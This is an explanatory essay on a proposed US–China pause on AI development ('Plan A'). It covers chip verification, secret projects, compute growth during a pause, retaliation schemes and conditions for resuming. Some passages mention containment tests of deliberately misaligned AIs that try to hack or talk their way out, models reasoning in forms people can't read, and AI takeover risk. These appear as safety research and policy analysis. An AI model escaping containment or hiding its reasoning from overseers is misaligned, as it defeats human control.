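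Astral Codex Ten calls the first step easy, because only a few companies design AI chips, only a few factories can make them, and all are in the two countries or in places heavily dependent on them. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records should lead to many of the others. The Plan A team estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of Kokotajlo's interview, put its initial cost at less than $10 billion and say it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

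The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. In one case the team modelled, China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the team's estimate that China could get 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute this way without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. The median is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, the AI chip used in TasteVal. The commenter points out that if a human brain does about a million billion calculations per second, this many chips can do at least as many as 1.5 million brains. A hidden project that learned to use chips as efficiently as the brain would have a very large research staff.

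A member of the Plan A team is less worried. In a discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, this person says the hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the agreement, and would struggle to use the permitted expert-level AIs for its research because inspectors would be watching what those AIs did. The team estimates around a 10% chance that such a project reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the agreement collapses or badly weakens by then.

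These are guesses from a model, made by the people who designed the plan. But even they think open failure is about five times as likely as a successful secret project, which is a good reason to judge the plan by what happens when it breaks down as well as by how hard it is to cheat.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a secret project needs. Suppose it has a fixed stock of chips, smaller by some factor than what a leading company had when the pause began. The time until better algorithms make up the difference is:

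months needed = (4.5 ÷ pace) × log₂(how many times less compute it has)

Here 4.5 months is the doubling time for software efficiency from the earlier illustration, and the pace is how fast algorithms improve during the pause, compared with today.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Project with 1/30 of the compute | Project with 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 22 months | 3.7 years |
| A third of today's | 5.5 years | 11 years |
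| A tenth of today's | 18 years | 37 years |

If inspectors monitored only chips and let research continue as before, a project of the size the Plan A team fears could match a pre-pause leader in under two years. For a pause to last a decade or more, algorithmic progress would have to be several times slower than it is now. The table also assumes that no single discovery, such as a brain-like algorithm, suddenly cuts the compute AI needs.

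It may be too pessimistic in another way. Some methods work only at large scale, and one commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, small projects would gain much less from research at the big companies, and even today's pace would look more like the bottom row. But this is one person's estimate, and researchers with only a few chips would look for methods that work at small scale.

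Baker and colleagues think states probably can't prevent violations forever. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If that takes longer than expected, states could slow the spread by limiting chip production, and perhaps also experiments that need a lot of compute.

### Publishing research, restricting it or limiting chips

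The AI Futures Project's Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress and also requires companies to publish their research. The countries in the agreement decide which published methods are too dangerous to use. Publication makes it harder for a company to build a secret lead, and lets outside researchers judge whether a system is safe. One critic of the plan supports this part because people can't respond sensibly to AI if they don't know how it works. The drawback is that a hidden project can also use the published research, including the methods forbidden to companies that follow the agreement.

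A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes almost the opposite, mainly to slow the whole field down. Only researchers with a security clearance would be allowed to know about advanced methods, and passing them on would be a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would work permanently inside American AI companies, and Americans inside Chinese ones. The reader points out that the United States has long restricted knowledge of military radar, and that the Transformer spread because Google published it.

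Secrecy would keep dangerous methods from small groups but not from the two governments. Another participant replied that if someone discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it, and each could use it without the other noticing. The agreement would then hold only if each government feared misaligned AI enough to hold back even when it could cheat undetected. Kokotajlo adds that limits on what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, although he is open to such limits if the political will appears.

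The third remedy is to limit chips and let research continue more slowly. One participant thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, because researchers could run far fewer experiments. That estimate depends on how much AI research relies on compute, which nobody has measured well. The Plan A team objects mainly that algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects, so it would rather hold back algorithms and let compute grow.

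Publishing research mostly protects against a company or government that hides a breakthrough, while secrecy protects against small groups. Limiting chips protects less against either, but it prevents the build-up that would make a collapse of the pause so dangerous.

### Who would gain power

A pause could also let the companies with the best models keep their lead, because nobody else would be allowed to catch up. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), accuses Anthropic of making this worse by using its top model for its own frontier research. Howard proposes instead that whichever company has the best model stop using it to advance the frontier, while everyone else gets access to it. He argues that the frontier would then stop advancing and no single company would pull ahead.

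This would spread power more widely, but it wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion. The second-best company could use the best model to build a better one. It would then be in first place and have to abstain, and the next company could do the same. Howard would rather open recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible than slow it down. He made the proposal to show that companies which claim to want a slowdown aren't acting like it.

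To address the worry about power, Plan A proposes sharing the benefits of AI while limiting the speed of its development. Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same rate, people everywhere could use the resulting AIs, and other countries would get data centres and part of the new wealth. Companies and governments would gain less of an advantage than in an ordinary race. But two governments would jointly control the most important technology in the world, and other countries would be observers with little say.

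Another danger of inspection is that equipment able to monitor every large computer could also help a government to spy. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to large-scale AI work, have both sides examine the devices, and require several parties to approve any attempt to shut chips down. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's chip rules with American rules on controlled medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The comparison is a fair answer for the rules on selling chips, but it is less convincing for devices that record what the chips compute, because those records could reveal users' private thoughts and pharmacy inspections don't.

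The agreement would also shrink America's lead over China. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson, gives the United States 80% of world compute and China 8% before the agreement, and 35% and 20% in 2040. Published algorithms would remove most of America's lead in methods. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be much more likely to win the race, which Davidson fears could end in a global dictatorship. He doesn't think this danger outweighs the reduced risk of AI taking over. And China has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it permanently behind, so the United States may have to give up some of its lead to get an agreement at all.

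### How a pause could make the next crossing faster

Forethought worries more about the growth in compute during the pause. In Plan A, software progress pauses from about 2030, but the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Davidson uses these figures to calculate the total speedup, and the last column applies it to the earlier ten-doubling illustration, which took 17.5 months.

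| When the agreement collapses | Growth in compute since 2030 | Speed-up | An explosion of one year would take | The 17.5-month crossing would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks | About three weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day | Less than a day |

A failed pause would therefore make it much easier to cross the band in days, which is hard to do from today's pace. The extra chips would also weaken the best argument for expecting a slow crossing. If a shortage of compute for experiments would have prevented an explosion in 2030, a stock of chips 10,000 times as large might allow one. More chips wouldn't remove every delay in training and testing, though. By the equation used earlier, even a pace 600 times today's would be too slow to cross the band in a week if improvements took a week or more to reach the AI researchers.

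Unused ideas would add to the problem. Suppose researchers have found forbidden methods worth five doublings by the time the agreement fails. A company could combine them in one model and get halfway across the band almost at once. In the illustration, the remaining five doublings take three and a half months at the original level of compute, or about four days if everything goes 25 times as fast.

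Plan A would defend the agreement by threatening retaliation. The United States and China would each place nearly all their data centres where the other could destroy them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running. If one side broke the agreement, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy that side's data centres.

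Davidson doubts that this would work. The other side would have to detect the violation, decide and strike within days or even hours. It would also lose its own data centres when the violator struck back. To prevent a quick recovery, both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. The violator could copy its best models elsewhere before the strike. A president unsure how dangerous the explosion was might well join the race instead. Davidson suggests letting AI systems launch the strike automatically, which would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm would then be a catastrophe in itself.

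The alternative is to stop building chips and factories, and to raise capability slowly through better software. Its main drawback is safety. With plenty of compute, developers can use very large models that reason in readable text, whereas efficient software may rely on models that reason in a form people can't read. Better software is also more likely to leak to secret projects. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but would start with software, because countries can always build more chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy those they have already built.

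That argument is stronger if the Plan A team is right that the agreement is much more likely to collapse than to lose to a secret project. The harm from the build-up also depends on what would have happened without a pause. Making an explosion faster changes little if it was almost certain to be fatal anyway, but a failed pause could be far worse than no pause if limited compute would otherwise have kept AI progress slow and fairly safe.

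### What to show before resuming

People who end a pause deliberately, rather than because their agreement has collapsed, have the advantage of deciding how much to release at a time. They would first need evidence on several points.

The most obvious condition for resuming development is that the existing AIs are under control. In Plan A, researchers deliberately make some AIs misaligned, in very secure conditions, to see whether they can hack or talk their way out. Other AIs and human experts keep attacking the defences. Passing these tests would justify a small increase in AI capability, but it would be little evidence that superintelligence could be controlled.

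Inspectors would also have to show that they can catch a violation quickly enough. Suppose that in realistic drills, inspectors need ten days to find secret research in a declared data centre, and governments need another five to stop it. If the parties can accept one doubling of software efficiency in those 15 days, they could let progress run up to nine times as fast as today. If finding the violation took three months, they would have to hold progress to about today's pace.

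If compute has grown a hundredfold during the pause, the parties could let companies use only 1% of it for AI research. That would equal the compute of all the world's chips when the pause began, and a smaller share would be safer. The rest could serve customers or work on safety. The parties would need to know which model each group of chips is running and for what purpose, because moving even a few percent of the chips from customers to research could multiply the compute behind an explosion. Unused algorithms need similar treatment. Developers could introduce them one at a time, starting with those that make AI easier to understand, and test each new system before adding the next.

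Raising the ceiling in steps would make mistakes easier to reverse. After each step, the parties would measure how long the next doubling was taking and repeat the containment tests on the stronger AIs. If a doubling came sooner than predicted, they would stop, because they had relied on that prediction to judge the step safe. They could go back to the previous model, but researchers would still know the method that produced the new one.

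Somebody also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to raise the ceiling. The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan calls it half a deal, because it covers in detail how countries would see each other's compute but has no procedure for deciding what to do next. The AI Futures Project replied that open research and the threat to destroy data centres would be a big improvement on their own, and that countries could work out the rest case by case. That may be realistic about diplomacy, but it leaves the most dangerous decision to a negotiation under pressure. If the ceiling rises only when both countries agree, either can block it to gain an economic advantage, and secret projects catch up while they argue. A ceiling that rises automatically on a fixed date could rise before the AIs are ready.
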